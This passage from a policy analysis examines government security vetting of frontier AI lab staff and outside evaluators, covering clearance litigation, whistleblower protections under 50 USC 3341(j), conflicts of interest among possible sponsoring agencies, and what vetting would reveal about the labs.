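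The government appealed, and three D.C. Circuit judges heard Zaid's case together with the law firms' cases on May 14, 2026. The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, argued that courts could not review such orders even if the president targeted all Catholics or all Jews (Curriden 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*). The government took the same position on a person who lost a clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's case page, *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*, which lists the oral argument as the latest event.

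Judges Srinivasan and Pillard questioned how far that power could go, while Judge Rao asked whether precedent left the court any room to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that supports the law firms, noted that the panel also asked whether the orders' clearance provisions could be separated from the rest. The firms could therefore win on everything except clearances.

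If the government wins on clearances, a sponsor that used them could drop a critic and no court in Washington could review the reason. Such a ruling would not directly govern a civilian sponsor that handled no classified information. Courts can also make intelligence agencies follow procedures they owe their own staff. In July a divided appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA to let officers fired over diversity assignments appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. A court could enforce a procedure for Ruth only if she was owed one.

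### Staff who resign with a warning

Some employees resigned from frontier labs in 2026 and publicly warned about what the companies were doing. They had already given up their access to the weights, but a sponsor could still affect whether they worked at a lab again.

Someone leaving the industry for good could ignore this pressure. It would weigh more on a mid-career researcher who wants to leave one lab over safety and join a more careful one. Some evidence suggests that departing staff respond to this kind of pressure. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. Most people kept quiet about the agreements until Vox reported on them in May 2024, and the company then released former employees from them. But nobody has measured how vetting would affect lab staff, and some would speak out regardless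 of the consequences.

A clearance would also restrict what departing staff could say. Everyone who receives one signs a lifelong agreement not to reveal classified information, and people who have worked with intelligence often have to submit their writing for review before publishing it. A researcher who had attended a few secret briefings might need a government office to review her resignation essay. Vetting without a clearance would not impose this review requirement, so any sponsor has a good reason to avoid clearances where the work does not need them.

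### Whistleblower law stops at the clearance

Congress has tried to prevent officials from using security clearances to punish whistleblowers. Section 3341(j) of title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids officials to revoke an employee's clearance, or threaten to, because the employee lawfully reported wrongdoing to certain supervisors, an inspector general or Congress. The law covers both civil servants and employees of government contractors.

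The section would not protect Ruth, because it covers only clearances and decisions about access to classified information, and her approval to handle the weights would be neither. Even a cleared colleague would have limited protection. The section does not cover leaks to journalists or let employees take their case to court, and reviewers must give great weight to the agency's view of the security threat.

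Other laws mostly restrain employers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but a state cannot control how a federal agency vets people. The whistleblower provisions in the Great American AI Act would not by themselves protect employees from retaliation by the vetting agency either.

Congress could fill this gap by extending the rule in section 3341(j) to cover access to model weights and letting employees go to court. Recent votes suggest this would not be easy. In May the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 9–8 along party lines to reject an amendment by Wyden to strengthen whistleblower protections in intelligence law. He notes that some of those protections had appeared in the committee's bills for the previous five years. The bill does require inspectors general to tell intelligence whistleblowers within seven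 days how to contact the committees securely, but that would not cover a lab employee like Ruth.

A civilian sponsor might secure the protection more easily, because committees that handle commerce or science could write it into the sponsor's statute without reopening the argument over intelligence whistleblowers. A military or intelligence sponsor would start from section 3341(j), and its lawyers would probably resist giving Ruth rights in court that the agency's own employees lack.

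### Who would vet the evaluators?

Outside evaluators now work inside some frontier labs. Suppose a nonprofit wants to send a Canadian evaluator to examine a lab's unreleased model. If she can copy the weights, the sponsoring agency should vet her as well as the lab's staff, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit her as easily as it could recruit an engineer. If she can only send the model questions and read records of its behaviour, she may not need vetting.

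If only the lab could submit an outside evaluator's name for vetting, it could delay the applications of evaluators it didn't want while rushing its own engineers through. The evaluator's nonprofit should be able to apply directly. It should also be told if she is refused, but not the private details, so that it can send someone else and notice if the sponsor keeps refusing its most critical people.

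A sponsor that required clearances would normally exclude Leila because of her citizenship. An intelligence sponsor would also have a conflict of interest. The NSA leads the group that designs the government's own review of new models, so if it vetted evaluators, it would be choosing who could contradict its findings. CAISI would have the same conflict because it tests models too. A separate civilian office would have less reason to care what an evaluator concluded, although its department might.

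Security clearances would give evaluators access to useful information about threats, but could also give the government a say in what they publish. An evaluation group might sensibly have one or two people cleared for secret briefings and have others write the public report. That would work only if the lab and the sponsor let uncleared evaluators see the commercial model.

### What the government would learn about the labs

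Vetting could also improve oversight of the labs. A sponsor would need a list of everyone who can copy each lab's model weights, which no federal agency is known to have today. The sponsor might find that one lab gives this access to 700 people and another to 90, or that an administrator who changed jobs a year ago still has it. Investigators would talk to employees and their former colleagues without the lab's lawyers present.

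Vetted employees could also tell Congress things they cannot tell the public. Suppose the NSA hires a lab to look for weaknesses in encryption, and a researcher thinks the lab is storing the results carelessly. Giving a journalist the classified details would be a crime, but with a clearance she could take them to the intelligence committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants more contact of this kind. It favours faster clearance decisions, or one-time access to particular secrets, for leading AI researchers. It says it has repeatedly heard that the government does too little to engage them on foreign spying.

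Passing the vetting might even protect a critic. A lab would find it harder to dismiss Ruth's complaint by calling her a security risk if the government had just investigated and approved her. If her approval carried over to a new job, she could leave for an evaluation group without waiting months for another check.

These benefits are real, but most do not require government vetting. Congress could order labs to report who can copy their weights without asking staff about their private lives. Ruth does not need a clearance to talk to a senator about a commercial model, but her confidentiality agreement and fear of losing her job stop her. A whistleblower law would address both more directly than vetting would.

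The sponsor would also learn more about the lab's staff than about its models. Employees could tell investigators whether they think a model is safe, but they would be afraid to if the agency kept their opinions in a security file, so a separate office should take safety complaints.

The information's usefulness would depend on who received it. The Pentagon would learn a lot about companies it negotiates with and might be tempted to use a lab's staffing problems to get better terms. It could brief the Armed Services committees, which also oversee its AI contracts. A civilian sponsor could publish a comparison of the labs' access controls if it left out details that would help a thief. It would need help from the intelligence agencies to understand the foreign threat and might not be free to repeat what they told it.

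An intelligence sponsor could combine what it learned from the labs with secret reports and give the intelligence committees the fullest account. Those committees could question officials and withhold money, but they could not freely warn the public. Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the 2027 bill partly because of intelligence activities described in its classified annex. They said they were deeply concerned about the activities but could not say what they were.
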